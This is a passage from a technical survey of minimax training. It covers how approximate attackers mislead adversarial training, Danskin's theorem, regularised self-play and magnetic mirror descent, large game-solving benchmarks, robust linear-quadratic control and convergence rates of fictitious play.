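The left side is the robustness lost by training against an approximate attacker. Robustness is lost only when the attacker's error differs between defenders. If the error is the same for every defender, the right side is zero, however large the error is. For example, an attacker that always falls 0.4 short of the best attack still ranks the defenders correctly. The left side also can't be negative, because d\* has the lowest possible worst-case loss. So e(d′) must be at least as large as e(d\*), which means the search is never more accurate on the defender that training selects than on the one it should have selected.

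Suppose training has to choose between two models:

| | True worst-case loss f | Oracle error e | Measured loss f − e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Training picks B, whose true worst-case loss is 0.4 higher than A's. The inequality allowed a difference of up to 0.7.

Model B could be an ordinary model. Suppose the attacker can move an image along a line by up to 1 in either direction, and B's loss is 0.9 at the right end and 0.2 at the left end. Right next to the original image, a tiny bump makes the loss rise to the left. FGSM computes the slope at the original image, moves all the way left and reaches a loss of only 0.2. PGD could get stuck on top of the bump if it started from the same place, but from a random point to the right of the bump, it could climb to 0.9. Tramèr and colleagues used this principle to design an attack that takes a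 small random step before computing the gradient. It did significantly better than FGSM under the same pixel limit.

The example also shows why a somewhat larger inner budget can make a large difference. If a longer search reduces the error on B from 0.7 to 0.41, B's measured loss is 0.49 and training still picks it. If the error falls to 0.39, the measured loss is 0.51 and training switches to A, so the true worst-case loss drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Even an imperfect attacker can lead training to the robust model, as long as its error on the fragile model minus its error on the robust one is less than the difference in their true losses.

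All this assumes that training finds the lowest measured loss. Gradient descent might settle on A without coming near B, so the inequality limits the possible damage but doesn't show that any will occur. The one-step experiments show that such damage can occur. It is less clear how far multi-step attacks remove the danger. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks against several kinds of attack and found no such collapse, but *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that multi-step training still suffers from the degenerate minimum.

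A text experiment separates e from f almost perfectly. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the output scores of a film-review classifier so that it was almost 100% confident in every answer. This changed none of its answers, so every altered review that had fooled it before still would. But its accuracy under one word-substitution attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%, because the attack uses changes in the classifier's confidence to find substitutions that work, and the confidence now barely moved. When they corrected the confidence before attacking, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

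An oracle can also be weak because it maximises the wrong quantity. Image attacks usually maximise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose the first of three labels is correct, and one change to the image gives the labels probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, while another gives them 0.49, 0.51 and 0. The cross-entropy is 1.08 after the first change and 0.71 after the second, so the attacker chooses the first, although only the second causes a mistake. A larger inner budget won't correct this. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) traces several failures of adversarial training to the zero-sum formulation. In the paper's alternative, the attacker looks for the wrong label whose score it can raise furthest above the correct label's, while the defender still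 minimises cross-entropy.

Other remedies don't strengthen the attacker's search. Tramèr and colleagues added attacks computed on fixed, separately trained networks, so the defender can't influence the strength of those attacks. Their best model won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers couldn't see the defending model. Mądry and colleagues replied that this isn't an effective defence against an attacker who can see the model, since PGD reliably finds successful attacks on networks trained this way. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) instead changes the defender's loss, adding a penalty when an attack shifts the network's output scores. This made several one-step methods more robust, probably because it smoothed the loss. Gradient-based search works better on a smooth loss, so the same weak search may also have missed fewer successful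 attacks. The result counts against the claim that only a stronger attacker can help.

### Why the additive bounds still hold

The additive bounds still hold here. Model B has a measured loss of 0.2 and an oracle error of 0.7, and its true worst-case loss is their sum. If developers knew that the error was at most ε for every defender that training could reach, the inequality above would limit the lost robustness to ε. But they don't know the error beforehand, and training affects it. A developer who tested the attacker on model A would find no error and might conclude that the search was exact, but training would then move to B, where the error is 0.7.

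The bound for many rounds has the same weakness, because it includes the average oracle error against the defenders that training visits. The earlier calculation of how to divide a million steps assumed that this error depends only on the length of the search. If training drifts towards defenders against which strong attacks are hard to find, the error can grow from round to round even if the inner budget stays the same.

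*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions that rule this out. It proves convergence for a multi-step attack that reuses some of its gradients to save time, with a bound that includes a fixed term for the attacker's errors. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the attacker's change, meaning that it has a single peak and curves downwards around it at no less than some minimum rate, and that the same constants hold for every defender. Each additional step then shrinks one part of the error by at least a fixed factor, whichever defender the attacker faces. If the factor is 0.9, ten steps leave 35% of that part and fifty steps leave 0.5%.

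Real networks don't appear to satisfy the strong concavity assumption. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with restarts, the runs ended at many separate peaks with lower loss between them, but a strongly concave loss has at most one peak. The proof also excludes networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero.

### When the training step points the wrong way

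So far, the argument has compared finished models. A weak search can also spoil an individual training step. After finding an attack, developers hold it fixed and move the defender's parameters θ in the direction that lowers the loss on it. They usually justify this with a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Let $f(\theta) = \max_a u(a,\theta)$, and suppose that u is smooth enough in θ. If a single attack a\* achieves the maximum, then

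$$\nabla f(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, u(a^*,\theta)$$

So the defender can treat the worst attack as if it were fixed, even though a different attack may be worst after the step. If several attacks tie for the maximum, the rate at which f changes in a direction h is the largest of the rates for the tied attacks:

$$f'(\theta;h) = \max_{a^* \text{ optimal}} \; h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, u(a^*,\theta)$$

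The theorem does not cover attacks that are only nearly the worst. Suppose that one attack causes a loss of 0.5 + θ, another causes a loss of 0.4 − θ, and θ starts at 0. The first attack is worse, so the defender should lower θ. If the oracle returns the second attack, an error of only 0.1, the defender raises θ instead. After a step of 0.1, the loss on the second attack has fallen to 0.3, but the worst-case loss has risen to 0.6. An error of 0.001 could also reverse the direction, because two attacks with almost the same payoff can have completely different gradients. The additive bound still holds here too. Once θ is above 0, the second attack is more than 0.1 short of the best, so an oracle whose error never exceeds 0.1 must return the first attack, and the defender lowers θ again.

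Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks weren't smooth and that PGD finds only local maxima. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the training step still helps against an attacker confined to that region. They also observed that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Their tests with other attacks are better evidence, because the loss they observed was f − e, which falls whether f goes down or e goes up. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also says that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" to an approximate search, but that the method generally works in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of a different failure, in which the attack found has a gradient of zero, so training can't proceed even though the true worst-case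 loss could still fall.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that when several attacks tie for best, a step based on one of them can fail to lower the worst-case loss, even if the search is exact. This contradicts a corollary of Danskin's theorem stated by Mądry and colleagues, that a step based on any one optimal attack lowers that loss as long as the gradient isn't zero. Cevher's talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a counterexample with one parameter. The loss is θ times δ, and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every choice gives a loss of 0, so all are optimal. If the search returns δ = 1, a step of size s moves θ to −s. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the loss rises to s, whatever the learning rate.

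In that example, θ = 0 was already the best possible defender, but with two parameters a step can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two attacks tie, and changing the parameters by θ₁ and θ₂ changes the first loss by 3θ₁ + θ₂ and the second by −3θ₁ + θ₂. A step against the first attack alone changes θ₁ by −3s and θ₂ by −s. The first loss falls by 10s, but the second rises by 8s, which raises the worst case by the same amount. Lowering θ₂ alone would have reduced both losses. Latorre and colleagues' method searches for directions like this, which work against several optimal attacks at once.

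Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties have much the same effect once the step is large enough. They also seem to be common. Cevher reports that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at clearly different points with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues found the similar losses reassuring, but the different endpoints suggest that a single attack does not reliably give the direction the defender should move in.

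In practice, the damage seems to be modest. Latorre and colleagues found that their method made CIFAR-10 networks robust faster early in training, provided that the networks had smooth activations and no batch normalisation. With ReLU and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and they say that current theory can't explain why. Raina and colleagues adapted the method to text and saw large gains in accuracy under attack, but these were largely illusory. The method's gradient rescaling had made the classifier extremely overconfident, which disrupted the attacks in the same way as deliberately rescaling its outputs.

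### Training against the attacker's algorithm

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, accept that the attacker won't find the maximum and treat the opponent as the limited algorithm it is. The defender minimises $u(\hat a(\theta),\theta)$ directly, taking into account how its own changes will alter the attacker's answer:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,u(\hat a(\theta),\theta) = \nabla_\theta u + \left(\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_a u$$

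Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. The second term describes how the attack would change if the defender changed. It is zero at an exact maximum inside the permitted set, where small changes to the attack make no difference to the payoff, but it remains when the search stops early. Computing it requires differentiating through every step of the search, which Fiez and colleagues estimate takes at most twice as much computation as running the search.

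In return, the method has a guarantee that ordinary training lacks. If the attacker's response varies smoothly with the defender's parameters, the objective falls almost steadily, up to random noise, so training can't cycle. It approaches a point where no small change gives a significant improvement. The method was tested on a tiny generative adversarial network where the usual approach of updating both players together is known to cycle. It converged when the opponent was restarted from scratch in each round and run for ten steps. Without the second term, it still converged, but more slowly.

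The guarantee weakens as the attacker gets stronger because, in the general case, the bound on how sharply the attacker's answer can change grows exponentially with the number of search steps. If each step multiplies the bound by 1.1, it reaches 2.6 after ten steps and about 13,800 after a hundred. Fiez and colleagues saw no such growth in their experiments. The theory also doesn't cover PGD, because bringing an attack back inside the permitted set isn't a smooth operation, so their test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, used gradient ascent without that correction. Over five runs, the full gradient produced more robust networks than the usual one, including against attacks with different step sizes and numbers of steps. The benefit of differentiating through the attacker therefore extended beyond the particular search used in training, although the other attacks were similar to it.

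The objective in the guarantee is still f − e. Its full gradient is the gradient of f minus the gradient of e (where both exist), so the method will raise the oracle error whenever that lowers the measured loss. In the two-model example, it could move steadily towards model B and stop there. The convergence guarantee would hold, but the defender's true worst-case loss would be 0.9. Ordinary training holds the attack fixed during each step, so it doesn't follow the gradient of e as directly. But if it drifts into a region where the search fails, the attacks there are weak and do little to push it out. Fiez and colleagues also allow the attacker to run several algorithms and keep the best result. The oracle error is then the smallest of the individual errors, and a defender can raise it only by making all the searches fail at once.

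Convergence and robustness are therefore separate questions. Training can converge to a fragile model, and it can fail to converge even when the attacker's search is perfect, as in the linear game that Balcan and colleagues analysed.

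## Third view: train both players together instead of computing best responses

The training loops in the first two views all include a step where one player searches for a best response while the other stays fixed. On the third view, developers should drop that step and update both players together, a little at a time, so that nobody has to judge whether a search came close enough to a true best response. To prevent cycling, they add a regularisation term to each player's objective, which pulls the player's strategy towards a reference strategy.

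The two approaches differ in degree. Let k be the number of updates the attacker makes for each update of the defender. With k = 1 the loop is self-play, as in the red-teaming game in which a language model attacks itself. As k grows, the attacker's answer approaches a full best response. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) combines the two extremes. In each round, its algorithm computes a full best response to each player's strategy, as fictitious play does, but then moves the strategy only one gradient step against that response. The strategies themselves then converge, so the algorithm does not need to average over past play, which is complicated in games with many moves.

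### The game u = xy

Suppose the attacker chooses a number x, the defender chooses a number y, and the payoff is u = xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. In self-play with step size η, each player follows its own gradient:

$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x$$

Squaring both and adding them cancels the cross terms:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, so after 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. Each player moves in the right direction given the other's position, but together they move around a circle, and a straight step tangent to a circle always ends slightly outside it.

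Now add a penalty of strength α on each player's strategy. The attacker maximises $xy - \frac{\alpha}{2}x^2$ and the defender minimises $xy + \frac{\alpha}{2}y^2$, so the updates become

$$x' = (1-\eta\alpha)x + \eta y, \qquad y' = (1-\eta\alpha)y - \eta x$$

The cross terms cancel again:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = \big[(1-\eta\alpha)^2+\eta^2\big](x^2+y^2)$$

With α = η = 0.1, the bracket is 0.9901, and each step multiplies the distance by about 0.995. After 1,000 steps, the players are about 145 times closer to equilibrium than at the start. The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size, since the bracket is below 1 only if η < 2α/(1+α²). With α = 0.01 and the same step size, the distance would grow by about 0.4% per step.

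Giving the attacker more updates also helps, but less. Suppose both strategies are limited to between −1 and 1, there is no penalty, and the attacker takes k steps before each defender step. The defender's exploitability is then |y|. While neither player is at a limit, (x, y) moves around an ellipse, with x² + ky² roughly constant. If both start at 1, the limit on x shrinks the ellipse until it just fits, and y then swings between about −1/√k and 1/√k. With steps of 0.1, exploitability then peaks near 1 for k = 1, 0.2 for k = 25 and 0.1 for k = 100, so halving it takes four times as many attacker steps. An exact attacker would do no better than k = 100 here, because the defender's steps of 0.1 keep overshooting zero. If the defender also computes exact best responses, both players jump between −1 and 1 forever.

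### What the penalty costs

In this game the penalty pulls both players towards zero, which happens to be the equilibrium. Change the payoff to u = (x − 1)(y − 1), so that the equilibrium is at x = y = 1, and keep the penalties. Setting each player's gradient to zero gives

$$y - 1 = \alpha x, \qquad x - 1 = -\alpha y$$

For α = 0.1, the solution is x ≈ 0.891 and y ≈ 1.089. Training converges to this point reliably, but that point is 0.14 from the equilibrium. A weaker penalty would reduce the bias, but the players would need more and smaller steps.

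Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, analysed a general method of this kind, magnetic mirror descent. A player whose current strategy is π_t updates it to

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q_t(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here q_t(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the opponent's current strategy, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first penalty pulls the strategy towards a reference ρ, called the magnet, and the second limits how far it can move in one step. The solution has a closed form:

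$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \big[\pi_t\,\rho^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

Let L measure how quickly the players' gradients change as their strategies change. If η is at most α/L², each step multiplies the players' distance from the penalised equilibrium, measured by a quantity similar to squared distance, by at most 1/(1+ηα). In the game u = xy, L is 1, so α = η = 0.1 just meets this condition. Magnetic mirror descent with ordinary squared distance then multiplies that squared distance by exactly 1/1.01 per step, which equals the bound. With α = 0, the method becomes plain gradient self-play, which cycles or diverges.

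A fixed magnet still leaves a bias. With a uniform magnet, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes play worse ones. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that the final exploitability therefore stays above zero, except in rock-paper-scissors, because its equilibrium is uniform.

*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the bias by moving the magnet. It solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new magnet, and repeats. The magnet ends up at the equilibrium, where it no longer pulls the players away. In the game u = (x − 1)(y − 1), each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by α/√(1+α²), which is about 0.1. Starting with the magnet at zero, the distance falls from 1.41 to 0.14, then 0.014, then 0.0014.

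Yu and colleagues prove that every round brings the players strictly closer to equilibrium until they reach it. The proof assumes that each penalised game is solved exactly. When the method measures distance by entropy, the proof also assumes that some equilibrium gives every strategy positive probability. *NashDreamer* states that there are no known convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet, but this proof provides one. The proof doesn't extend to the neural-network version, for which Yu and colleagues list no guarantee.

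Moving the magnet also brings back the need to set an inner budget, the number of updates to make before each move. With α = η = 0.1, getting ten times closer to the penalised solution takes about 460 steps. But this inner problem converges at a known rate, unlike the search for a best response to a neural network.

### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues tested the third view in large games by comparing generic policy-gradient methods with deep reinforcement learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR reduces regret separately at every decision point and has been very successful in poker. Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's action probabilities in whatever direction raises its expected reward. The best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), designed for single-player problems. They hypothesised that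 well-tuned policy-gradient methods do at least as well as the other three families in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

The update rule for magnetic mirror descent raises the expected payoff, penalises distance from a magnet and limits the size of each step. PPO also raises the expected payoff and limits its steps, and its usual bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of actions, acts much like a uniform magnet. Yet PPO had appeared in earlier papers mainly as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had copied settings from single-player problems and so set the entropy bonus too low.

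To avoid judging one approximate search by another, they wrote software that computes exact best responses in five games:

| Game | Situations a player can face | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
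| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

In the phantom and dark games, players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose another or, in the abrupt versions, lose the turn. One exact evaluation took about 30 to 90 seconds. Leduc poker, which many earlier papers relied on, has only 936 situations that a player can tell apart.

They compared seven algorithms. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle, and ESCHER represented CFR. The generic policy-gradient methods were PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent, which they implemented as PPO with an extra penalty. The seventh, R-NaD, is a less standard policy-gradient method that regularises the rewards.

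Every algorithm used the same network size and optimiser, and trained for 10 million steps per run. For each algorithm in each game, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 random settings with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs. Most settings were the published defaults multiplied by a power of two between 1/8 and 8. They then reran the best five settings in each case with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because a setting that did best over three runs may have been lucky.

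The three generic policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and did about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER did badly in every game and PSRO in most, though some PSRO runs found an equilibrium in Dark Hex. Dark Hex is unusual because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, and so doesn't need to randomize. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

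The entropy bonus had a large effect on the results. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. This fits the game u = xy, where a penalty of 0.1 stopped the growth and one of 0.01 didn't, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

Training each of PSRO's best responses for longer made the results worse. Rudolph and colleagues had first trained each response for between 125 and 8,000 games, which may have been too few to produce a strong opponent, so they raised the range to between 2,500 and 160,000. In Abrupt Dark Hex, the exploitability achieved by the best tenth of settings rose from 0.75 to 0.93, where 1 is the worst possible. In all four board games, the median setting now scored 1. The total budget was still 10 million steps, so longer training for each response left fewer rounds. If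 a game lasts ten moves, for example, 160,000 games use 1.6 million steps, and the whole run has room for only about six responses.

Exact responses don't remove the need for many rounds either. In a separate test without neural networks, 512 rounds of exact fictitious play left an exploitability of 0.19 in Abrupt Dark Hex, 0.10 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.29 in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The best variant of CFR got below 0.001 in all three games. Fictitious play came as close to zero as CFR only in Dark Hex. Double oracle can also need very many rounds in the worst case.

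Rudolph and colleagues stress that they haven't established the hypothesis. Four of the five games are alike, they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and better settings might lie outside the ranges they searched. All the algorithms also seemed to still be improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking might change in longer runs.

The comparison also changed more than the outer loop. NFSP and PSRO found best responses with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and trained separate networks for the two players. PPO used policy gradients and one shared network. Part of PPO's advantage could come from these differences. The starting value for its entropy bonus also came from Sokota and colleagues' work on closely related games, whereas NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc poker. I think the results are good evidence that any comparison should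 include self-play with enough regularisation, but weaker evidence that best-response loops are inferior when their oracles are equally well developed.

### Later comparisons

R-NaD also updates its reference from time to time, so its poor results seemed to be evidence against moving magnets. Yu and colleagues suspected that its less developed update rule was the cause, and built their own method on standard policy gradients. Their method's exploitability was similar to or lower than that of earlier methods in Leduc poker, Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) builds on two regularised versions of PPO, one with a uniform magnet and the other with a magnet that follows a moving average of the network's parameters.

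Theory has also moved towards this view. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that regularised policy gradients reach an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. The paper itself criticises generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method PPO normally uses to judge which actions helped. Rudolph and colleagues used GAE throughout, so their PPO results may not be the best that policy gradients can achieve.

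Some 2026 results favour best responses. *GARIP*, which introduces a regularised method with a moving reference, also tests fictitious play on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. Fictitious play reached an exploitability of 0.043, compared with 0.076 for the new method, 0.30 for R-NaD and 0.54 for magnetic mirror descent. But the regularised methods ran at their default settings, and *GARIP* reports that they tie once each is tuned. Fictitious play also used exact best responses, which are easy to compute in such a small game. With neural networks in Coin Game, a newly trained opponent gained slightly more against fictitious self-play than against naive self-play, but the results varied too much between runs to separate the two.

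*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) presents a new version of double oracle and reports that this version reached the lowest exploitability in its experiments. The test games include Kuhn and Leduc poker and a version of Liar's Dice with one three-sided die per player. Rudolph and colleagues had argued that such games are a poor guide to large ones. In a small game, a player meets the same few situations repeatedly and can learn precise probabilities for each, while in a large game it must play well in situations it has never seen.

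Other work tries to speed up best-response loops or improve their oracles. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, found that PSRO spends most of its running time simulating games. Keeping only a limited window of strategies gave them lower exploitability than existing methods that avoid the simulations. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games that involve bluffing, uses NFSP with PPO as the best-response learner. This version did better on average than a Q-learning version in three of six games, and its wins were by larger margins. The choice of oracle can therefore change how well fictitious play does, which is one reason not to treat Rudolph and colleagues' ranking as a comparison of the loops alone.

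None of these results overturns the five-game comparison. The clearest wins for best responses come from small games, where an exact or nearly exact oracle takes little computation.

### How many updates in robust control?

Robust control offers a cleaner test of how many updates each player should make, because researchers can calculate the equilibrium exactly. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a controller learns to keep a machine stable while an attacker learns to disturb it. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the linear-quadratic case, in which the machine's state changes linearly and costs are quadratic. One of their examples has a single state s, a control u and a disturbance w:

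$$s_{t+1} = 2.7\,s_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t$$

The controller sets u = −Ks and the attacker sets w = −Ls, so each player chooses one number. Each step costs the controller s² + u² − 2.0736w², where the last term charges the attacker for its disturbance. Starting from s = 1, the total cost is

$$\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)^2}$$

as long as the quantity in the lower bracket, which multiplies the state at every step, lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range the state doesn't die away. The equilibrium is at K ≈ −5.50 and L ≈ 0.88.

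Suppose training starts at K = −4.6, which keeps the machine stable if nobody disturbs it. The cost is 36.7 at L = 0, 51.3 at L = 1, 103 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4, and it grows without limit as L approaches 2.47, so the attacker has no best response. Extra attacker updates only push the machine closer to instability, and once it is unstable, the cost isn't well defined and learning can't continue.

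A safer start isn't enough if both players make too many updates per turn. Zhang and colleagues began at K = −6.6 and allowed 100 updates per turn. The attacker correctly found its best response, L ≈ −2.56. When the controller then trained against this fixed attacker, it moved towards K ≈ −2.92, where the machine becomes unstable. It did so because the cost it minimizes subtracts a penalty for the attacker's disturbances. At K = −3 the state shrinks very slowly, so the attacker keeps making large disturbances, and the penalties bring the cost down to about −54. The cost falls without limit as K approaches −2.92. An attacker free to adapt would stop making such large disturbances, but this one can't change until its next turn.

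Zhang and colleagues proved that training converges if the starting controller is robustly stabilising, the attacker finds its full best response after every controller update, and the controller's steps are small enough. A robustly stabilising controller keeps the machine stable, and no disturbance can raise its cost by more than the attacker's penalty for that disturbance. In the example, K = −6.6 is robustly stabilising and K = −4.6 isn't. Under these conditions, every later controller is also robustly stabilising, and the controller approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/N after N updates.

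This supports computing a full best response for the attacker but not for the controller, though it doesn't show that one is necessary. In simulations, one update per player usually worked from a robustly stabilising start, even when both moved at the same time. Training sometimes failed from such starts when the attacker made several updates per turn, so raising k isn't always safer. For the bad start at K = −4.6, Zhang and colleagues first adjusted the controller until it was robustly stabilising. Training with one update each then converged quickly.

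The proof requires an attacker with an unlimited inner budget. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022) showed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* that a fixed budget can be enough. In risk-sensitive control, the disturbance is random noise and the objective gives extra weight to very large costs, but the best controller is the same as in a linear-quadratic game against an attacker. They proved that, for any desired accuracy, a single number of inner iterations is enough for all controllers whose worst-case cost is within a given distance of the optimum. With enough inner and outer iterations, both fixed in advance, training gets as close to the optimal controller as desired.

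Their inner loop uses Newton's method, which typically needs far fewer iterations than gradient steps. In the example above, starting from L = 0, the first two iterations against the equilibrium controller give 0.840 and 0.883, and the exact best response is 0.8834. Against K = −4.95, which is only just robustly stabilising, the iterations give 1.74, 2.59, 2.98 and 3.12, and the exact best response is 3.15. Getting within 1% takes two iterations in the first case and four in the second. The theorem guarantees that this number stays bounded as the controller changes.

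The result holds only if the penalty on disturbances is high enough for the game to have a finite solution and the initial controller is already robust in much the same sense as in Zhang and colleagues' proof. Training with noisy updates still ends near the optimum, provided the noise is small. The theorem shows that a sufficient number of iterations exists but gives no simple formula for it.

Neural-network controllers don't have these guarantees, and they remain unstable in practice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that a strong attacker often drove a simulated walking robot into falls from which it learned little. Over five random seeds, weakening the attacker when the robot was already close to falling gave higher and less variable returns than leaving the attacker unchanged.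 Strengthening the attacker at those moments made training much less stable. The game with the weakened attacker isn't zero-sum, because the attacker loses reward whenever the robot is in danger, so the controller at its equilibrium may not be the one that does best against the worst disturbance.

### Learning the best response alongside the strategy

Self-play can cycle because the attacker has to relearn its attack whenever the defender changes. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) avoids this by learning a function that takes the players' current strategies and returns a response for each player. Each step updates the function once to increase estimated exploitability and the strategies once to decrease it. The responses adapt to the strategies they face without a separate search.

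The game u = xy shows the benefit. Let the learned attack be b(y) = cy, where c is a trainable number, so that the payoff is cy². The attacker's updates raise c. The defender takes into account that the attack depends on y, so its gradient is 2cy and its update is

$$y' = (1-2\eta c)\,y$$

With c = 1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies y by 0.8. Even a rough response function works here, because any positive c gives an attack with the right sign. In ordinary self-play, x may still have the wrong sign long after y has crossed zero.

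A second version of ApproxED keeps ten candidate responses for each player and updates the strategy against whichever currently does best. If only the best candidate learned, one could always do best and leave the rest untrained, which would reduce the method to self-play. Martin and Sandholm saw this happen in some games, so they update all ten, giving more weight to the better ones.

In their experiments, which used 64 runs per game, both versions converged faster than the competing gradient methods in u = xy, two-player Kuhn poker, rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. They also did best in a game in which a defender places one or two guards on a square and an attacker tries to stay far from them, and in training small generative adversarial networks. ApproxED converged and all the other methods diverged in three-player matching pennies and in a two-player game that Lloyd Shapley designed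 to make fictitious play fail, though neither game is both two-player and zero-sum.

The comparison covered only methods that also work when players choose from a continuous range of actions. It left out CFR, which Martin and Sandholm acknowledge might do better in the poker games. It also left out one method that takes several ascent steps for each update, so it gives little evidence of how ApproxED compares with a longer search. The networks were small. When a strategy is a neural network, the response function takes that network's parameters as input, which would be impractical for a model with billions of parameters.

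As with Fiez and colleagues' method, training can lower the measured exploitability by moving towards strategies for which the learned responses are poor. Keeping ten candidates makes this harder.

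## How many exact best responses does fictitious play need?

When the oracle always returns an exact best response, no errors accumulate and no weak attacker misleads the defender, but training is still impractical if the loop needs too many rounds. Fictitious play is the oldest loop with a convergence proof, and mathematicians have been trying to determine its convergence rate since the 1950s.

Let A be the payoff matrix, with a row for each attack and a column for each defence. After t rounds, $x_t$ counts how often the attacker has used each attack, and $y_t$ does the same for the defender. In the next round the players choose

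$$i_t \in \arg\max_i (Ay_t)_i, \qquad j_t \in \arg\min_j (A^\top x_t)_j$$

and each adds one to the count of the strategy it chose. The number $(Ay_t)_i$ is the score of attack i, meaning the total it would have earned against every defence played so far. The duality gap of the average strategies is

$$\text{gap}_t = \frac{\max_i (Ay_t)_i - \min_j (A^\top x_t)_j}{t}$$

Both terms of the gap come from best responses the players already compute, so developers with an exact oracle can calculate it every round. They can see when convergence is slow, but they can't predict how long it will stay slow.

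Fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors can be worked out by hand. If both players start on rock and break ties in favour of rock, then paper, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. Each run is longer than the last because the move that will take over starts from further behind. After r runs, t = r² rounds have passed and the top score is about 2r/3. The gap is twice the top score divided by t, or about $4/(3\sqrt t)$, so it reaches 0.01 after roughly 17,800 rounds.

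### Robinson's proof and Karlin's conjecture

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved convergence by an induction that removes one strategy at a time. The argument also yields a rate, which Harold Shapiro published in 1958. With m attacks and n defences, the gap is at most of order

$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$$

*On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) points out that this notation hides a factor of $2^{m+n}$ times the largest payoff. For a ten-by-ten game with payoffs of at most 1, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after about 10¹⁴⁴ rounds.

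Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ in games of any size. The conjecture was reasonable, since low-regret algorithms such as multiplicative weights achieve that rate, and an idealised continuous-time version of fictitious play does better, with a gap of order $1/t$. No faster rate could hold for fictitious play in general, because its gap in matching pennies shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/2}$.

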